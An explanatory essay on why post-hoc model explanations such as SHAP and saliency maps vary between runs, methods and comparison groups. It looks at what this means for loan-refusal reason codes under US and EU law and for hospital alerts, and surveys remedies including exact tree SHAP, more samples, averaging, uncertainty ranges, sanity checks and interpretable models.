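On a traditional credit scorecard, each factor earns points, and the lender approves applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. To explain a refusal, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant lost the most points compared with other people. Each factor has a numbered reason code linked to a standard sentence, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high". The lender prints the sentences for those factors on the refusal notice.

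The commentary on Regulation B accepts two groups for this comparison: applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and all applicants. A lender may also use another method if the results are substantially similar. In this invented case, the choice of group changes the leading reason:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
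| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Use of card limits | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 45 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant loses 25 points on her use of card limits and 20 on her payment history, so card use comes first. Compared with all applicants, she loses 30 points on card use and 35 on payment history, so payment history comes first. The scorecard is an interpretable model with no randomness, yet either factor can be defended as the leading reason. Replacing black-box models with simple ones would therefore remove only part of the problem.

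A machine-learning model usually doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender may use SHAP to produce them. The lender then combines related inputs, ranks the totals and looks up the codes. The grouping can matter as much as the scores. Say three measures of card use score 2 points each and a missed payment scores 5. The missed payment comes first if the lender ranks the inputs separately, but card use comes first, with 6 points, if the lender adds its three measures together.

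*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows how changing the comparison group can change an explanation from this kind of model. The paper explains a declined applicant's score by comparing her with applicants who passed. When it narrowed the comparison to passing applicants whose late-payment records were more like hers, revolving credit (mostly card debt) became the largest contribution, even though her record and the model had not changed. Applicants in the narrower group used an average of 27% of their available credit.

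### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate their accuracy.

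Because an algorithm may use data that applicants do not expect, the CFPB's 2023 circular warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the checklist in the Bureau's sample forms if it did not describe the real reason. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) gives the Bureau's example of a lender that reacts to where a person shops. "Purchasing history" would be too vague, so the lender would have to add details such as the type of shop or the goods.

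More detailed explanations can also be less stable. A broad code such as "purchasing history" might stay the same from run to run while the ranking of the specific purchases behind it changes. A lender could make its notices look stable by using broader categories, but applicants would then learn less from them.

Neither circular is in force. The Bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It argued that its guidance had increased the burden on companies, that it was reducing enforcement and so needed less guidance, and that nobody should have relied on non-binding documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

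The duty to give reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, so the withdrawal did not end it. National Law Review's list of core changes in the 2026 rule includes none to the statement of reasons. A lender with a black-box model must still give the applicant specific and accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on what counts as accurate. It probably also has less reason to expect the Bureau to check, although the Bureau pointed out that other federal and state authorities share much of its work.

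### Two runs, two letters

Suppose a woman applies for an $8,000 loan. The lender's model predicts an 18% risk that she will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. Its software uses SHAP with a random background sample of 100 borrowers, and the lender prints the two highest-scoring reasons. The scores add up to the difference between her predicted risk and the sample's average. If the average is 6% in one run and 7% in another, the scores total 12 points in the first run and 11 in the second.

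| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High use of card limits | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Missed payment last year | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Several recent applications for credit | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Short credit history | 1.7 | 3.0 |

After the first run, the letter lists her card use and the missed payment. She would probably use her savings to pay down the card, and would check the record of the payment. After the second run, the letter lists her recent applications and her short credit history. She would keep her savings, stop applying for credit and wait.

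She could lose the loan because of this difference. If the missed payment is a mistake in her credit file, only the first letter gives her a reason to dispute it. If she pays down the card and her predicted risk falls only to 14%, she will have spent her savings and the lender will refuse her again. She cannot tell from the scores in the table whether this will happen, because they compare her with other borrowers and do not predict how a change in her finances would affect her risk. The lender could find out by running the model on her application with the lower card balance.

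The invented scores change considerably between runs, but Hwang and colleagues found larger changes for one real applicant. Neither letter would alert an examiner, because each is specific and all four reasons describe inputs that the model scored.

It is less clear whether both letters are lawful. Once the lender has chosen a reference population, the exact SHAP scores for that population are fixed, and each run estimates them. If the exact scores rank card use and the missed payment first, the second letter names the wrong principal reasons by the lender's own method, and the lender could have avoided the error with a larger sample. If the two lists come from different reference populations, both can be exact, and Regulation B already allows lenders some freedom in that choice. A court might therefore take random error more seriously than a difference in method, but applicants would receive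 conflicting advice either way.

Thackshanaramana B proposes a safeguard for disagreements between equally accurate models. The lender would score how well the models' explanations agree for each applicant, with 1 as the best score. It would report the explanation if the score was above 0.7, but below 0.5 it would treat no explanation as the official reason and send the case to a person. Explanations scoring above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with those of another model that wasn't used to calculate the score.

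The proposal fits the law poorly. ECOA requires a lender to state the factors it scored, and models it did not use have no bearing on that. An explanation of the lender's own model could be accurate even if every other model disagreed with it. Sending the case to a human reviewer does not remove the duty to give reasons either. A reviewer who makes a fresh decision can state her own reasons, but if she only confirms the score, the lender must still explain the score. Low agreement between models is more useful as a warning to the lender that its reasons may change when it next retrains its model.

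### The right to an explanation in Europe

On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled part of the dispute over whether European privacy law contains a right to an explanation. The case, C-203/22, concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not want to disclose how the assessment worked.

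The court held that a person subject to such an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The firm does not have to describe every step of the calculation, but a complicated formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. If the firm claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against hers.

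The words "actually applied" make this another demand for faithfulness, but the ruling does not settle what a firm should do when its method gives a different account on each run. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This counterfactual explanation avoids the arbitrary ranking of inputs, and a firm can verify it by running the model on the changed data.

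Counterfactuals are unstable in their own way, because even a true one may hold only if everything else stays the same. Suppose a lender tells a man he would have been approved with a monthly income of €2,400 instead of €2,000. He finds a job that pays €2,500, applies again and is refused, because the model also counts a recent change of job against him. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves more generally that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about how the model decides unless it comes with a region of stability, meaning the range of other changes over which it still holds. In the paper's loan example, the applicant learns that changes in his job or number of dependants could alter the result.

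The man in the example would have been better off with a more modest letter telling him that his income had to reach €2,400 while he stayed in his present job. The court's test could allow such a statement, and the firm could write it without revealing its formula.

### The professional in between

Financial firms owe an explanation directly to the person affected. A loan applicant, for example, has only the lender's letter to act on. In medicine, a professional usually stands between the software and the patient. The ward doctor can examine the patient, order a scan, reject the alert's reasons and explain the treatment in her own words. If the inputs listed in the alert change overnight, the patient may never know and may come to no harm.

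A doctor can also hide the problem by copying an unstable list of inputs into her notes. The list then becomes part of her own explanation, and a patient who later challenges the treatment has no reason to suspect that another run would have listed different inputs. If staff simply follow the scores, their judgment no longer protects patients, and US law gives patients no general equivalent of the adverse action notice.

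Lenders have some advantages over hospitals in meeting their heavier duty. A refusal letter does not have to go out within minutes, so a lender has time to run SHAP on a larger sample, while a ward alert needs its list at once. Many lenders can also fall back on a workable scorecard, whose points are stable even if the lender still has to choose a comparison group.

Some US states are also adding human review to financial decisions. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's new rules cover automated decisions about existing loans and specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review. A reviewer would help most if she could examine the case itself, as the ward doctor does, for example by asking for a payslip or checking a disputed payment with the bank. If she sees only the score and its list of reasons, she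 cannot tell any better than the applicant whether another run would have produced the same list.

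## Making explanations more stable, and relying on them less

Hospitals and lenders can make explanations more repeatable in several ways, but each addresses only some causes of instability. For example, more computing reduces the random error in a SHAP list, but someone still has to choose which patients the software should use for comparison. Even a perfectly stable explanation can misdescribe the model. For some decisions, it is better to use a model that people can read, or to rely on evidence of how well the tool performs.

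### Exact computation for tree models

If a model consists of decision trees, SHAP software does not have to sample combinations of inputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that calculates what proportion of all the combinations would lead to each leaf, the end of a branch where the tree stores a prediction. This is much faster than trying every combination. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the number of steps grows in proportion to

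$$T L D^2 \quad \text{instead of} \quad T L M\,2^M$$

where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves on a tree, D the greatest depth and M the number of inputs. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each, a depth of 5 and 97 inputs, the first expression is 400,000 and the second is more than 10³⁵.

Exact computation removes the randomness and takes little computing time, but it works only for tree-based models. The developer still has to choose how the software treats an unknown input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two options. The path-dependent version uses the proportions of training patients who went down each branch. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs from a reference group.

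The choice can change the explanation considerably. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients. Twenty of them breathed fast, and 16 of those 20 also had raised lactate, as did four of the other 80. A model with a single tree checks breathing first, then lactate. It predicts a 50% risk for patients with both signs and 10% for everyone else. A new patient with both signs gets these scores:

| Version of tree SHAP | Points to respiratory rate | Points to lactate |
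|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| Interventional, using all 100 patients | 16.8 | 16.8 |

Both versions are exact and divide the same 33.6 points. The equal scores seem more sensible because the model raises the risk only when both signs are present. The path-dependent version gives breathing more points because the tree checks it first. If another tree made the same predictions but checked lactate first, lactate would get the 28.8 points. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that both versions calculate exact Shapley values for an approximation of the intended quantity.

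The interventional version avoids this problem, but its scores still depend on the reference group and on any random draw used to form it.

### More samples and fixed seeds

Other types of model usually require sampling. If the individual samples of an input's score have a standard deviation of s, the typical error in the average of n samples is

$$\text{typical error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose s is 20 points and lactate's true score is one point higher than respiratory rate's. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the software will rank them wrongly this often:

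| Samples | Typical error in each score | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 36% |
| 400 | 1 point | 24% |
| 1,600 | 0.5 points | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | Less than 0.1% |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background sample from 100 people to 1,600, the typical error should have fallen to about a quarter, but the top-three lists still differed in 19% of the pairs of runs. Near-ties probably account for much of this. If computing time grows in proportion to the sample, explaining each borrower would take nearly three minutes instead of ten seconds. That is too long for a nurse with an urgent alert, though not for a lender writing a refusal letter.

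A developer can find out how many samples are enough by repeating the calculation. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) repeated a sampled Shapley calculation 150 times at each sample size and compared the spread of results with the exact answer. The exact answer may be infeasible to compute for a large model, but the spread alone would show whether the ranking of the top inputs keeps changing.

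Fixing the random seed is easy, but it makes an explanation reproducible without making it more accurate. If the saved background sample contains too few patients with raised lactate, the software will overstate lactate's importance for every patient whose lactate is raised. If an auditor averaged thousands of these explanations, the error would remain, whereas errors from fresh samples would largely cancel out. Developers should therefore test several seeds before they fix one.

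### Averaging over runs and over models

Averaging the explanations from ten runs on the same model has about the same effect as one run with ten times as many samples. Averaging over retrained models addresses a different problem, which is that equally accurate models can rely on different inputs.

In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example from cancer research. They split a set of genetic data into training and test sets in three different ways and trained a classifier on each split. All three classifiers achieved perfect scores, but their top three genes differed. A laboratory that chose genes for expensive follow-up tests from a single run could easily waste money.

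Their remedy is to resample the data many times, retrain the model each time and combine the results for each input:

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

P₀ is the share of runs in which the input had no importance, m is its median importance in the other runs, and s is the standard deviation across runs. An input with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64 if it matters in every run. A stronger but more variable input, with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 4, scores only 36. The ranking reflects stability as well as importance, so it isn't a list of the largest effects.

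Xiang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 inputs, only ten of which were related to the outcome. With 1,000 retrained models, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. With ten retrained models, eight still did, using about a hundredth of the SHAP computation, but the lowest-ranked of the ten fell from 85th to 317th. With a single SHAP run, five ranked in the top 12 according to the paper's table (four according to its text), and the strongest input received no importance. That run may have been unusually bad, but the risk of getting such a result is a reason not to rely on a single run.

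An explanation averaged over many models describes patterns in the data, so it may misdescribe the one model a hospital uses. Suppose one model gives a patient's lactate 20 points and respiratory rate none, while an equally accurate model does the opposite. The average gives each input 10 points. If the hospital uses only the first model, a nurse who relies on the average will wrongly think that respiratory rate contributed to the alert.

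The hospital could instead use the average of the two models' predictions as its risk score. The average of their SHAP values would then correctly explain that score, because the SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of their SHAP values. However, the hospital would have to run and maintain both models.

### Showing the uncertainty

Software can also show how uncertain the scores are. An alert might give lactate 12 points with a range of 8 to 16, respiratory rate 11 with a range of 7 to 15, and blood pressure 4 with a range of 3 to 5. The nurse could see that lactate and respiratory rate both matter more than blood pressure, but that it is uncertain which of the two matters most.

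*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes ranking inputs in tiers like these. It considers uncertainty in the predictions stored in a tree's leaves, and checks whether the gap between neighbouring inputs stays above zero across the plausible range. A developer can measure how much uncertainty a ranking tolerates by increasing the assumed amount until the order no longer holds.

Ranges can also represent other kinds of uncertainty. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) uses statistical models that give each Shapley value a 95% credible interval, and tests how often the interval excludes zero for inputs with no real effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) calculates ranges for whole types of data instead of single inputs.

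A display should state which uncertainty its ranges cover. If they cover only sampling error, they can be narrow even though retraining the model would reverse the order of the list. Ranges also take longer to read, and some clinicians already skip explanations because of the time they take. Tiers create a legal difficulty for lenders because, if six inputs share the top tier, the lender still has to decide which to name as its principal reasons for a refusal.

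### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

All these remedies can leave a hospital with an explanation that is repeatable but barely reflects how its model works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for this problem.

The first test replaces a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful saliency map should change. The second test shuffles the labels on the training images and trains a new network, which can only memorise the wrong answers. For example, if a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps do not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

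Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed in these tests, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A hospital that tested only whether its maps stayed similar after retraining might have given Guided Backpropagation an excellent score.

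People could not reliably spot such failures by looking. With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised many of the network's layers. But the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels they marked as counting for or against the prediction. Both methods multiply by the input image, so the image shows through even when the network's contribution is meaningless.

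SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations in Meyer and colleagues' retraining experiments. Its explanations also changed when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, which is some evidence that its stability does not come from insensitivity to the model.

Later work has weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of randomisation tests depend on the task. Most photographs have one main object, which even a poor method may outline, so the study used images with more than one object and trained networks to recognise only one of them. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and passed. Failing a randomisation test is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless in every setting. Passing proves even less, because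 a map can respond to the network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

### A test framework from FDA scientists

Four FDA scientists have proposed a framework of four criteria for assessing the explanations in medical imaging devices. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025; final journal version January 2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues said they wanted to start a discussion. They illustrated the criteria with two kinds of saliency map, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on 150 synthetic mammograms.

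| Criterion | What it measures | Result for the mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How little the map changes when the image changes slightly | Maps varied with radiation dose and rotation |
| Plausibility | How well the map matches the known location of the lesion | Ablation CAM did better |
| Fidelity | How well the map reflects the model's calculation | Ablation CAM did better |
| Usefulness | Whether clinicians do the task better or faster | Not tested |

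The maps changed even while the model's accuracy stayed stable. However, one example rotates the image by 50 degrees, which is a large change. Changes in radiation dose are closer to everyday practice, and synthetic images let the researchers vary it without exposing anyone to extra radiation.

The consistency criterion compares explanations of similar images, so it does not cover every cause of instability. A hospital that uses SHAP would also need to rerun the same case with different random samples and repeat the tests after each model update. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* describes a broader stability test that includes resampling the data and comparing groups of patients.

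Lago and colleagues recommend testing an explanation for consistency, then plausibility, then fidelity, and involving clinicians only if it passes. This saves doctors' time, but testing plausibility before fidelity is risky. In their example, a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background of an image. A map that highlights the background is faithful but implausible, so a developer who discards implausible maps could discard the one that reveals the flaw.

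The framework is not binding, and the paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers would have to choose and justify their own thresholds for each use. It is still more specific about testing explanations than the FDA's official guidance on decision support. Its scorecard records the method, the software version and known failures, which would give hospitals information they often lack.

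### Naming the method and testing several

Elangovan and Ting want regulators to go further because, in their chest X-ray experiment, which of two networks was more stable depended on the explanation method. They propose that developers who claim their devices are explainable should name the method in their regulatory submissions and validate the explanations again if they change it. Regulators would then check that hospitals use the method they assessed. They also want researchers who make claims about how stable explanations are to report results from at least two methods with different mathematical foundations.

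Naming the explanation method takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. The name alone is not enough, however, because a method can have more than one version, as tree SHAP does. A submission would also need to state settings such as the reference group and the number of samples.

Elangovan and Ting argue that a developer who tests only one explanation method cannot claim that a model's explanations are stable in general. They accept the usual objection to testing several methods, that different methods measure different things and need not agree. Their argument is correct, but a manufacturer that displays only LayerCAM maps can still make the narrower claim that those maps are stable, and testing Grad-CAM++ would add little support for that claim.

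Another suggestion is that benchmarks penalise networks whose stability scores vary between methods. But a network that scored a low 0.2 under both methods would avoid this penalty, so benchmarks would also have to report the scores themselves.

Several methods are most useful to developers looking for faults, who can investigate why the results differ. Clinicians usually cannot.

### Interpretable models

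Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation, which might misrepresent how the model reaches its decisions.

Bouzinier and colleagues describe software that applies a sequence of rules to each genetic variant, and the first rule that fits decides whether to select or reject it. For one variant, the published record shows 13 tests that did not apply, including poor data quality and being common in the population. The fourteenth detected a particular inheritance pattern and selected the variant. The whole procedure reduced about 5.6 million variants to 55 for closer examination. Running the same rules on the same data gives the same record, which is faithful because it lists the steps the software actually took. The example does not show how accurate the rules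 are.

An interpretable model may be less accurate. Judging by the Yale data, if one random patient who deteriorated were compared with one who did not, NEWS would give the higher risk score to the wrong patient about 17% of the time, and eCARTv5 about 10% or 11%. The difference could matter on a busy ward. But an interpretable model that used more of eCARTv5's 97 inputs might be more accurate than NEWS.

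*Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, a review of 67 medical imaging studies, reports that interpretable models had a ranking accuracy 5% to 7% lower than black boxes. It suggests that this gap may be a fundamental limit, but an average over published models cannot establish that, since some developers may have put more effort into their black boxes. The review also reports that post-hoc explanations misrepresented the model in 55% to 68% of cases. That would be a serious failure rate, but the exact figure depends heavily on how each study measured faithfulness.

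*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model. Hospitals and lenders would do well to try, because they can then measure how much accuracy they lose on their own data. Interpretable models may be harder to build for images than for structured records, where each input already has a meaning.

Retraining can still change an interpretable model, and with it the reasons for a patient's prediction, but anyone can see what changed by reading the old and new versions.

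### Validation, monitoring and stated uncertainty

A hospital can also rely less on explanations of individual cases and more on evidence about how the tool performs, as many critics of explanations recommend. That evidence has to be more detailed than one accuracy figure. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty*, a review of AI for eye disease, recommends reporting performance separately by disease severity, device, image quality, age and other characteristics. A doctor could then see whether the tool works for patients like hers.

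Hospitals can continue this testing after installation by monitoring the tool's predictions. Suppose a tool gives each of 500 ward patients a 20% risk of deteriorating. If its predictions are accurate, about 100 of them should deteriorate, though chance could usually move the number anywhere between 82 and 118. If only 60 deteriorate, the tool has probably become unreliable for these patients, perhaps because the hospital's patients or treatments have changed. But staff may also have prevented some deteriorations by responding to the alerts, so the hospital should check what care these patients received before it adjusts the model.

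A tool can also decline to give a result when an image is unlike its training data. The corneal review argues that detecting such images and safely abstaining matters more than most published performance measures. A stable explanation may only make a wrong prediction for an unusual patient more convincing. Abstaining leaves the doctor without help for some of her hardest cases, but she knows that she has to make the judgement herself.

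Zabolotnii and colleagues propose allowing a tool to do more as the evidence for it grows. At first, the tool could only flag possible problems. With more evidence of reliability, it could recommend actions for a person to review. It could take limited actions of its own only after convincing evidence of safety. This is a sensible principle, but someone has to decide how much evidence each step requires.

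Monitoring can reveal that alerts have become less accurate without showing why. It also doesn't help a loan applicant who wants to know why she was turned down.

### Matching the remedy to the use

A remedy that works for one purpose can mislead people in another. An average over 1,000 retrained models can help a laboratory choose genes to study, but it would be wrong in a refusal letter because the lender used only one of those models. The most suitable remedies for the main uses are probably these:

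| Use | Suitable remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a ward alert | Local validation, monitoring and abstention, with uncertain inputs shown in tiers | The doctor still has to find the cause |
| Explaining a loan refusal | An interpretable scorecard, or precise scores for the lender's own model against a fixed comparison group | Another comparison group could give different reasons |
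| Finding faults in a model | Several explanation methods and randomisation tests | The developer still has to test each suspicion |
| Reviewing a past decision | A saved copy of the screen, model, data and settings, plus many reruns | Whether the clinician used the explanation |
| Choosing genes to study | Averages over many retrained models | Whether the genes cause the disease |

A hospital with a limited budget should pay for validation and monitoring before it tries to perfect the explanation under each alert. If the alerts are often wrong, a more stable explanation will not make them useful. A lender has less freedom because the law requires it to give accurate reasons, even when its model predicts defaults well. If it cannot produce reasons that stay the same when the explanation method is run again, it should use a simpler model.
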